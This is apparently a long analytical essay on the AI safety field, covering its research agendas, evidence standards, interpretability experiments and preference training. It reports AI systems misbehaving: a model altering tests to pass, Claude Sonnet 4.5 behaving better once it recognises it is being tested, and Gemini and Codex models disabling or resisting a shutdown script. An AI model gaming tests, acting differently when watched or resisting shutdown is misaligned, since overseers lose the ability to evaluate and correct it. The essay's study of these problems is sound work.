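The reviewers call their review shallow. They spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the subjects, and mostly found work already published as a paper or post. The output totals count some papers more than once, since a paper may belong to several agendas, but they are accurate enough to show that nearly four-fifths of the listed output comes from the first three groups.

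For each agenda the reviewers also wrote a theory of change, a short account of why the work would help. These accounts show where the agendas' assumptions conflict. The largest effort is what they call iterative alignment, in which developers keep adjusting a model's outputs through training until it behaves well. The reviewers say this approach assumes that progress will be fairly smooth, that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than good behaviour, that models do not form hidden aims of their own during training, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people successfully at its first attempt. Researchers on AI control instead assume that the model is misaligned and actively trying to get round its safeguards, and ask whether a developer can still get useful work out of it.

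The two approaches draw different conclusions from the same observation. Suppose the cheating model, after more training, passes a thousand tests without altering any of them. A researcher in iterative alignment would see this as good evidence that the training worked. A control researcher would reply that the model would also pass if it had learned to recognise tests, and would want a second system to monitor its work after release. More tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because each researcher can already explain a pass.

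Other groups disagree about what kind of assurance is possible. Proponents of "guaranteed safe" AI want a quantitative guarantee that a system's outputs, such as computer code, meet a formal specification. Some theorists think such formal verification may be too hard, and try instead to prove that a safety process would work in the limit, given enough data, training time and network capacity. The "Scientist AI" proposal would avoid much of the problem by building systems that model the world without acting in it. Most interpretability research assumes that future AI will run on the same kind of mathematics and hardware as today's, but one group of theorists rejects this assumption. If it is wrong, tools for reading present models will not transfer, and researchers will be in roughly the same position as the railway dispatchers. Interpretability researchers also disagree about whether to aim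 for a complete account of a model's workings or for simpler tools that solve a particular problem.

In multi-agent work, some researchers think their colleagues have misunderstood the goal. One group holds that many classical alignment problems arise from trying to separate human values from the practices in which people live by them, which it considers impossible or impractical. If so, training a model towards an abstract list of values would never be enough. But an engineer who trains models could accept every result this group publishes and still not know how to train them differently, so the dispute may matter less in practice than it sounds.

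The reviewers grouped work into agendas by similar methods, similar aims or, in some cases, who works with whom, so the 74 agendas are not 74 rival theories. Medicine has dozens of specialties too, and patients don't take that as a sign that doctors disagree about the body. Many of the agendas could operate together as layers of protection. A developer can filter the training data, train the model, monitor its written reasoning and restrict its access without deciding which agenda's assumptions are correct. A researcher may also work on control because she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that training will fail, even if she expects it to succeed.

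There is some sign that researchers agree on the problems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches research agendas to a list of 13 problems in alignment. The reviewers judged that 29 agendas bear on the risk that goals learned in training will not carry over properly to new situations, 26 on the risk that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors, and 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values. Some agendas count towards more than one problem. The reviewers found no agenda that bears on the worry that plans good enough to solve alignment might be too complicated for people to check. The list comes from a single researcher, and the review's website describes it as "noncanonical". The matching is also the reviewers' best guess, so the apparent agreement may partly reflect their own judgment.

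### Whether a list of priorities is a theory

The Singapore document is the most official attempt to state what researchers agree on. Its organisers first combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a large scientific assessment backed by 29 governments, and from other attempts to rank research needs. They sent this draft to a steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The final version covers four areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient. Contributors came from rival companies and from 13 countries, including China and the United States.

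Three of the four areas overlap with the groups in Arb Research's review. Risk assessment includes evaluation, development covers training methods and the specification and verification of a system, and control covers monitoring and intervention. Casper and Mindermann also list using non-agentic AI as a guardrail for agents, which is close to the Scientist AI agenda. People who disagree about whether training will work can all sign such a list, because it includes work that each of them supports.

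Agreement on priorities is still useful. Governments can use it to decide which research to fund, and companies can less easily dismiss a concern as one faction's. It resembles psychiatrists' agreement on their 1980 diagnostic manual, but an evaluator can't use a list of priorities to reach a conclusion about a particular model the way a psychiatrist could use the manual to diagnose a patient.

With a shared theory, researchers could also predict how an untested system would behave, and which other work would become unnecessary if one line of research succeeded. If interpretability researchers could reliably detect deception, for instance, they should be able to work out from the theory how much less monitoring a developer would need. Agreeing that interpretability and monitoring both deserve money doesn't answer that question. The field's basic vocabulary is also unsettled. Casper and Mindermann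 warn in a note to their glossary that different authors use "non-equivalent definitions", and their entry for alignment covers behaviour, goals and values but adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Someone who trains a model to behave well and someone who wants to know what goals it has can both claim to work on alignment, yet they may have little to teach each other.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain of a gap between professed and actual definitions, and there could be a similar gap here. Researchers may endorse a broad list at a conference and then work on only a narrow part of it. How they spend their money and time would be better evidence of their priorities than what they sign.

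### The claim that the field has no paradigm yet

Some researchers explain this disagreement by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, who held in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science has a paradigm, which at its simplest is an exemplary achievement that shows researchers what good problems and solutions look like. Before a science has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when writers disagreed about what light was and felt free to choose which observations to explain. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a similar claim about AI alignment in 2021, when he told newcomers that people in the field did not yet agree on the right questions to ask.

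If the claim is true, AI safety lacks much of what Abbott means by abstract knowledge, since its principles would hold only within one school. The assumptions that Arb Research lists fit the claim fairly well. So does a recollection the reviewers quote from the theorist Abram Demski, who says that research partners drifted apart over a decade because of deep differences in taste. Demski adds that one spring he and his usual colleagues seemed to have reached agreement. That concerns only one small circle, but Kuhn would expect such agreement as a paradigm forms.

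Kuhn's idea has drawn heavy criticism, including from Kuhn himself. Margaret Masterman, a philosopher who admired the book, counted 21 different senses of "paradigm" in it, so saying that a field lacks one may mean very little. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn withdrew the suggestion that early schools have no paradigm. He now thought that they share the same kinds of commitments as any scientific community, and that the nature of the paradigm changes as a field matures. On that view, the control researchers and the theorists would each have a paradigm already, and the open question would be whether either group can solve enough puzzles to attract the rest of the field.

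The label also fits most of AI safety badly. The three largest groups in the table work on neural networks with the standard methods of machine learning, and a student who had learned to train and test models would recognise most of what they do. These researchers share software, datasets, conferences and a sense of what a decent experiment looks like. But they also share nearly all of this with capabilities researchers, which weakens their claim to jurisdiction. Deep learning is the nearest thing AI safety has to a paradigm, and capabilities researchers know it at least as well.

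Practical occupations have often done without a settled theory. Doctors vaccinated people against smallpox for most of the nineteenth century before anyone could explain immunity. They could do so because they saw vaccinated patients survive epidemics that killed their neighbours. AI safety researchers have no comparable result for the dangers that worry them most, so they depend more than the vaccinators did on theory and on agreement about indirect evidence.

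### What counts as evidence

Field's paper borrows from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt to describe an old division over indirect evidence. People who take an engineering approach look at problems in existing systems and ask which are likely to get worse. Those who take a philosophical approach reason about the limiting case of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments about behavior that today's systems are not capable of. Instrumental convergence began as a philosophical argument. After reading a passage about AI risk, one of Field's respondents complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A safety researcher who takes the philosophical approach might answer that the kind of evidence of a catastrophe this respondent wants would arrive too late to be useful.

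*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to say what safety researchers should count as evidence. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and report its average performance. Navaie argues that alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when an adversary pushes it, and establish a limit on how bad the worst case can be. A model that behaves well 99.9 per cent of the time would succeed by the first standard, but the remaining 0.1 per cent is what matters by the second. Navaie compares this with aviation, where regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because nobody has the base-rate data to make such a number meaningful for AI.

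Navaie registered a plan to check how far published alignment work meets this standard, with two people coding each of at least 30 papers. The paper appeared before the full study was finished, but it reports a pilot of ten papers. Nine contained a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, one met the test for transparency, and one met the test for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

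The 95 per cent interval for that last figure runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. When a sample of n papers contains no positive case, Navaie's method sets the upper limit at z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For ten papers, that is 3.84/13.84. So even if the ten papers were a random sample, as many as a quarter of all alignment papers might report independent verification. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common, which seems reasonable, but the interval accounts only for sampling error and not for mistakes in coding the papers, all of which was done by one person.

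A more serious problem is that the measure counts only verification that a paper itself cites. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, too late for the paper to cite them. A finding that five other groups later confirmed would still score zero. The pilot therefore shows that researchers rarely arrange outside checks before they publish, but it provides much less evidence about how many results have since survived a check.

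Navaie also audited eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023, scoring each from 0 to 2 on eight principles. Four were about training models on human or AI preferences, two about red-teaming and safety evaluation, one about interpretability and one about robustness to attack. All four groups scored zero on full reporting and on accounting for uncertainty, which required a structured record of what the researchers did not know. One author did most of the scoring. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed on 83 per cent of the marks. Navaie chose the papers for breadth rather than at random, and presents the audit as a way to test the scoring system rather than to assess the field.

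The paper contradicts itself on independent verification. The text reports scores near zero for every group of papers, but the table gives 0.75 for preference training, 1.00 for both interpretability and robustness, and zero only for red-teaming. This may be because one version of the principle requires both a full replication package and a hostile replication by outsiders, so an audited paper might earn partial credit for releasing its code. Given the contradiction, the audit is not reliable evidence that independent verification was absent from these papers.

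Both exercises hint at a difference between branches of the field. In the pilot, all four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, while none of the six on preference training and interpretability did. Researchers who study attacks naturally report them, but the difference also means that a preference-training paper can count as good work among its readers without a test that a red-teamer would consider the minimum. This is at least a mild disagreement over competence, though ten papers are far too few to establish how deep it goes.

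Neither exercise compared safety papers with capabilities papers. Navaie writes that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI as well, so the figures cannot show that safety researchers are more careless than capabilities researchers. Even if the two groups are equally careless, safety researchers may need to be more careful, because an executive weighing a safety finding against a launch date has some reason to want a second team to confirm it, particularly if acting on the finding would cost the company money.

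Navaie's remedy is a code of eight principles, including advance registration of study plans, hostile replication of major safety claims, and a running register of uncertainties. The aim is auditability, meaning that outsiders could reconstruct and contest a claim. Navaie does not promise that a claim which passes is true. Such a code could give researchers who disagree on a conclusion a common way to test it. Navaie recognizes that a company that accepts hostile replication while its competitors do not will fall behind, so journals, funders or regulators would probably have to impose the rules on everyone.

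### Whether the community is too closed

In a 2024 article, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the habits by which its members produce and accept knowledge. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people with overlapping interests in effective altruism (trying to use evidence to do the most good), longtermism (giving great weight to the far future) and existential risk have merged into one community. In their view, building that community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

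A student might, for example, read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from the same network, enter an essay competition that it funds, and then publish research that others discuss on the forum. Each step may select for people who already accept the premises, though nothing in this is improper and a young medical researcher's path is fairly similar. According to Navaie's summary, Ahmed and colleagues found a small group with close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a large influence on policy for its size, and a danger of intellectual monoculture. Navaie also cites a critic, Williams, who warns that deference to high-status members could suppress ideas that challenge the prevailing view.

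Several members of the field whom McLean interviewed in 2024 made this charge themselves. They thought the AI safety movement had been too insular, had relied too much on theoretical argument, and had put people off with strange or extreme views. That weakens the strongest form of the accusation, since a completely closed community would be unlikely to criticize itself this way. It also confirms that outsiders had not simply imagined the problem.

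A second reply is that the field has grown. Arb Research estimates growth of around 20 per cent a year, and its list of agendas includes work by civic theorists, neuroscientists and game theorists, many of whom owe little to effective altruism. The Singapore conference drew participants from governments, universities and companies in 13 countries. But the field's funding is less varied than its membership. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded Arb Research's review and, according to that review, several of the agendas it lists. Researchers who disagree about method may still have to persuade the same few grant-makers.

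Critics can accuse the field of both monoculture and fragmentation if the two charges concern different questions. The forum networks may have encouraged agreement about which dangers matter while leaving people free to pursue any remedy they found promising. This combination would be awkward for safety researchers in an argument with capabilities colleagues, who could attribute the agreement to recruitment and say the disagreement shows that the experts have not made up their minds.

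Navaie's answer to the charge is to require researchers to release their methods and submit major claims to hostile outsiders, so that the community's closeness matters less. This seems the most promising reply, because it doesn't depend on who the members are or what brought them into the field. Whitley's point about reputation applies here too. Safety researchers have a reputation system in their forums, prizes and fellowships, but high standing there means little to an engineer who has never visited the forums. If a rival team tried and failed to break a result, that engineer would have a reason to listen without knowing anybody in the field.

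## Experiments on whether interpretability can diagnose a model

Interpretability researchers have looked for failures in one of their own most popular methods, sparse autoencoders. Many of them worked on the method from 2023. It is meant to list the concepts a network represents at a given moment. If it worked well, it could help establish why the model in the earlier example altered the tests on its code. In 2025, two groups compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler techniques, which usually performed better.

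### Concepts as directions

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in its input. Two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a longer list defines an arrow in a space with more dimensions. Most interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the arrow extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present.

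In the simplest case, each concept would have its own neuron, which is one number in the list. Early researchers found some neurons like this in image models. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes one that responded to cars, partly because wheel detectors were firing lower in the picture. But when Anthropic, the company he runs, looked at language models, it found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This works reasonably well when only a few concepts are present at once.

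Suppose a network has only two neurons but represents three concepts. It represents French text as the direction (1, 0), computer code as (0, 1) and cooking as (0.6, 0.8). A recipe that expresses cooking at strength 5 produces the activations 3 and 4. Neither activation alone identifies cooking. A French commentary on a computer program, with French at strength 3 and code at strength 4, would produce the same pair.

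A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations, x, into a much longer list of strengths, f, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. The learned directions form a dictionary, and researchers call its entries latents. In the standard early version, training minimises this quantity:

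loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, with a weight, λ, that the researcher sets. Every direction has length 1, so training cannot reduce the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. Some later versions penalise the number of active latents instead.

With λ at 0.1, French at 3 plus code at 4 reconstructs the activations (3, 4) perfectly, with a loss of 0.7. Cookery at 5 also reconstructs them perfectly, with a loss of only 0.5, so training favours cookery. Researchers hope that the shorter description is usually the one the model uses. But the autoencoder would still use the cookery latent if the text were really a French commentary on a program. A faithful reconstruction from a few latents therefore does not prove that the dictionary contains the right concepts.

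After training, a researcher or another AI system looks at the texts that activate a latent, or feature, and writes a description of it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Anthropic also amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, which a plausible description alone could not show.

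A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects the model's activations on requests that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. She then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. She usually does this with logistic regression, which statisticians used long before language models existed. A probe can only detect what it was trained to detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, which would be very useful to an evaluator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model.

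### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their negative results in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, some of which used one of four jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to do something it would normally refuse). They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with two new jailbreaks. Some harmless examples looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

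Detectors based on a few latents coped worse with unfamiliar requests than the linear probe did. The team had expected them to cope better, because they would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training examples. Detectors with about 20 latents could fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

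The sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the dataset. One of the latents that best separated the harmful from the harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before running the comparison, so the probe benefited too, and the final scores slightly understate what the autoencoders contributed.

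Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, they used one set of examples to choose the best of five standard methods and another to measure its performance. They then repeated this with sparse autoencoder probes added to the choices. This is much like an engineer having to choose a tool before knowing how well it will work. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoders also did not help when data was scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

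A latent's label can mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent that apparently stood for living rooms, and it scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When they translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent tracked the English phrase, so a safety team that relied on its label would have missed the same idea in another language.

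Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used a whole prompt instead of only its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6 per cent of them, up from 2.2 per cent. That share fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave ordinary probes a better way to use the whole prompt. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that they repeatedly believed promising results that did not hold up once they found a stronger method for comparison. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

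A sparse autoencoder could lose to a probe because its dictionary is poor, or because "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts that no good dictionary would list as one. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, gives some support to the first. Its experiments used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The autoencoders can describe the activations quite well with the wrong concepts.

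The same experiments give some support to the general idea that concepts are directions, even though its best-known application failed the test. If a probe can pick out harmful requests almost perfectly with a single weighted sum, then a direction in the activations carries that information. But the model may not use this direction, so the probe's success is weaker evidence than an experiment in which changing the direction changes the model's behaviour.

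### One behaviour, many explanations

Some interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its answers as well as which concepts it represents. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour by itself, and try to identify the algorithm it follows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria for a good one, a property statisticians call identifiability.

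They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods always give the same answers, using different steps.

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing an internal value had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

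The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. This is encouraging because a language model uses the same neurons for many tasks. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that somebody would still have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

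Many of these explanations differ in ways that a safety team could ignore. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places in a model as two incompatible explanations, but they allow that a pragmatist could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Similarly, a doctor would not worry much about two diagnoses that led to the same drug. The ambiguity matters when the explanations lead to different treatments. If one account of the cheating model implies that clearer instructions would solve the problem and another implies that the model will cheat whenever it can, researchers need more evidence to choose between them.

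### Finding a planted fault

A direct way to test diagnosis is to give researchers a model with a fault that somebody else knows about. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such an experiment in March 2025. By Amodei's account, one team deliberately introduced a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

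The design is good because the experimenters know the right answer and can check the auditors' findings against it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's interpretability team admires the experiment but points out a weakness. The auditors had a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate search by meaning, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The experiment shows that auditors can find a planted fault, but it is much weaker evidence that they need interpretability to do so, or that they would find a fault that left no such documents.

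Anthropic met a more realistic problem when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic identified a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique known as steering. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

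This is the best evidence so far that interpretability can help with a diagnosis that matters. The evaluators' tests had stopped working, and information from inside the model partly repaired them. It is clearer that the zero was misleading than that 8 per cent is the right figure. DeepMind's team notes that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad conduct it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened, but calls it an important possibility to check. It also notes that sparse autoencoders did not beat ordinary steering at this task, although many researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions.

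### Whether to give up on a full explanation

In April 2025 Amodei argued that interpretability had become urgent because behavioural tests cannot rule out deception. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers when tested. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that could find lies, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks before a company released a model. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he said he would bet strongly on a true MRI within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

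Amodei's argument shows why such a tool would be valuable, but not that anyone can build it. The planted fault and the Sonnet audit each involved one kind of problem that someone had planted or already suspected. A scan that finds most problems would have to work when nobody knows what to look for, and sparse autoencoders were the leading hope for that. Amodei also runs a company that hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so outsiders have some reason to discount his optimism about the timetable.

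Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has called the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he wrote that he had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems because he doubted it, and that its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" for keeping the approach dominant for so long. His complaint is close to the worry about deference that Navaie takes from Williams. His scepticism carries some weight because he was right about the outcome, but the negative results so far mainly concern sparse autoencoders and would not rule out a better method.

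DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. By late 2025 it instead recommended choosing a real safety goal and then a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. The team says it spent much of 2024 reducing the error in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of activations, without knowing how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more once it asked whether the autoencoders could detect harmful requests. It now advises researchers to try prompts, probes and steering before more elaborate methods, and to review an unproductive line of exploration after about two weeks.

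Several readers objected that this was giving up. One asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed to predict the usefulness of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that once researchers judge a method by how well it changes a measured result, they favor work that meets that standard over work that produces understanding. The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should continue basic science, and accepts that "in a strictly technical sense" it is abandoning complete reverse-engineering. The team thinks that researchers are drawn to basic science anyway and that a little more pragmatism would help.

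The turn to proxy tasks seems to have made interpretability more useful for diagnosis. Very little working theory was lost, since nobody could say what the old measure of progress meant for understanding a model. Another reader quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners recognise as acute, so proxy tasks might eventually lead to a better theory. But success on a proxy task with one model gives little reason to expect success with the next. If subtracting a direction exposes misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5, somebody still has to explain when the technique would fail on a different model. Without that explanation, interpretability researchers have what Abbott would call a craft, a useful set of techniques that they have to test again whenever the models change.

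### Reading unspoken words

Anthropic's researchers kept looking for general theory. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that models keep a small set of concepts available for reasoning and reporting, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically. They borrow the idea of a "global workspace" from neuroscience, where it describes information that many parts of the brain can use at once.

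Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words that a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. To build it, they calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by its J estimates what they contribute to the final layer, and the model's last step converts the result into scores for words. The averaging is meant to find concepts that the model could talk about in many situations, rather than words it is about to write.

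The lists can contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted. In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and when they removed the corresponding representations, some hidden malicious behaviour appeared. They also examined two models that had learned to misbehave in training. One tried to satisfy the biases of the system that scored its answers, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other was inclined to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

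If the lens showed "trick" while the earlier model altered its tests, that would favour a diagnosis of cheating over one of misunderstanding. The absence of such a word would be much weaker evidence, because the lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token (a word or part of one), and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Multiple explanations are again a problem, since there are more word directions than dimensions and researchers can therefore describe the same activations with many combinations of words. Gurnee and colleagues deal with this by allowing only a few words at a time, but they call the exact number somewhat arbitrary.

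Their strongest evidence for a theory comes from a prediction about training. If a model reasons using concepts that it could put into words, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved in the original situations without direct training on that behaviour. When they removed the new representations, most of the improvement disappeared. In Abbott's terms, a general idea about diagnosis had produced a new treatment. The sparse autoencoder research had no comparable success.

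This result comes from the company that built the model, and early successes with sparse autoencoders also looked convincing before anyone tried strong alternatives. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from several experts Anthropic invited, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) addresses a question about consciousness, but a safety team could use the lens whatever the answer is. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, reproduces a small example on an open model. This suggests the technique works outside Anthropic, but it does not replicate the claims about hidden malice or training. Before relying on the lens in a release decision,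 a company would want to know how often it gives false alarms, how often it misses faults, and whether a linear probe would do as well.

### What a capabilities researcher could do without help

A capabilities researcher could probably learn most of these techniques in a few weeks. Linear probes are ordinary statistics, and the Jacobian lens uses the same derivatives that engineers compute whenever they train a network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that working with a model's internals is not inherently rigorous. It describes its team's advantage as a habit of asking what is happening inside a model, which most frontier machine learning researchers rarely do. This may be true, and experience in spotting misleading explanations is valuable. But such habits and experience are a weaker basis for a separate occupation than a body of theory that outsiders would need years to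 learn.

The team's study of shutdown shows how far simpler methods can go without looking inside the network. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, although its behaviour looked like the drive for self-preservation that safety researchers had long predicted. They acted on this diagnosis by telling the model plainly that shutdown took priority over the maths, and it then always complied.

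Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after receiving the same clarification. DeepMind's team guessed that models specialised for programming might treat the script as another puzzle to solve, but could not test this because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the models' internals.

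## Experiments on whether alignment training works and who can do it

DeepMind's team stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown by giving it a clearer instruction. When an instruction isn't enough, developers train the model further so that it behaves differently by default. In Abbott's terms, this is treatment. AI safety's most widely used product is a training method of this kind, which safety researchers helped to invent, and nearly everyone who has used a chatbot has used a model trained with it. The method worked so well that it became part of ordinary product development, and safety researchers gained less control over the work than one might expect.

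### Training on preferences

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It can then write fluently, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because questions on the internet are sometimes followed by others. Developers usually begin by having people write good answers for the model to imitate.

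Next, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. For two answers A and B, the reward model's predicted chance that a person will prefer A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, and it is 0.5 when they are equal. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published an equivalent formula in 1952.

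Suppose the model from the earlier example writes two answers to a request to fix some code. Answer A repairs the code, and answer B alters the tests. An untrained reward model might score A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, which puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. A rater chooses A. The penalty for this poor prediction is −ln 0.27, about 1.3. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce such penalties, so it might later score A at 2 and B at 0. The predicted chance is then 0.88, and the penalty falls to 0.13.

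In the last step the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract something for drifting too far from the original model:

adjusted score = r − β ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 2 but has become 20 times as likely as before gets 2 − 0.3, or 1.7. Without this deduction, the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

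The method depends heavily on what raters notice. If the rater had only checked whether the program passed its tests, she might well have preferred B, and the same procedure would have trained the model to cheat.

### How a safety method became product engineering

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems for goals that nobody could write down as a formula, and they connected this to the worry that an AI system's objectives might not match people's values. Raters compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

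In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models that customers were already using. They reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The raters judged which answers were better, which is not quite the same as judging whether the model was safe. But the result was valuable to a company selling a model, because a modest amount of human feedback did more for customers than making the network a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later that year, and its competitors soon used similar methods.

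A supporter of AI safety can read this history as proof that the field's knowledge is valuable. Safety researchers worked on the problem years before anyone was selling chatbots. Their solution also worked on much larger systems than the ones they had studied, whereas the railway dispatchers' knowledge did not generalize in this way.

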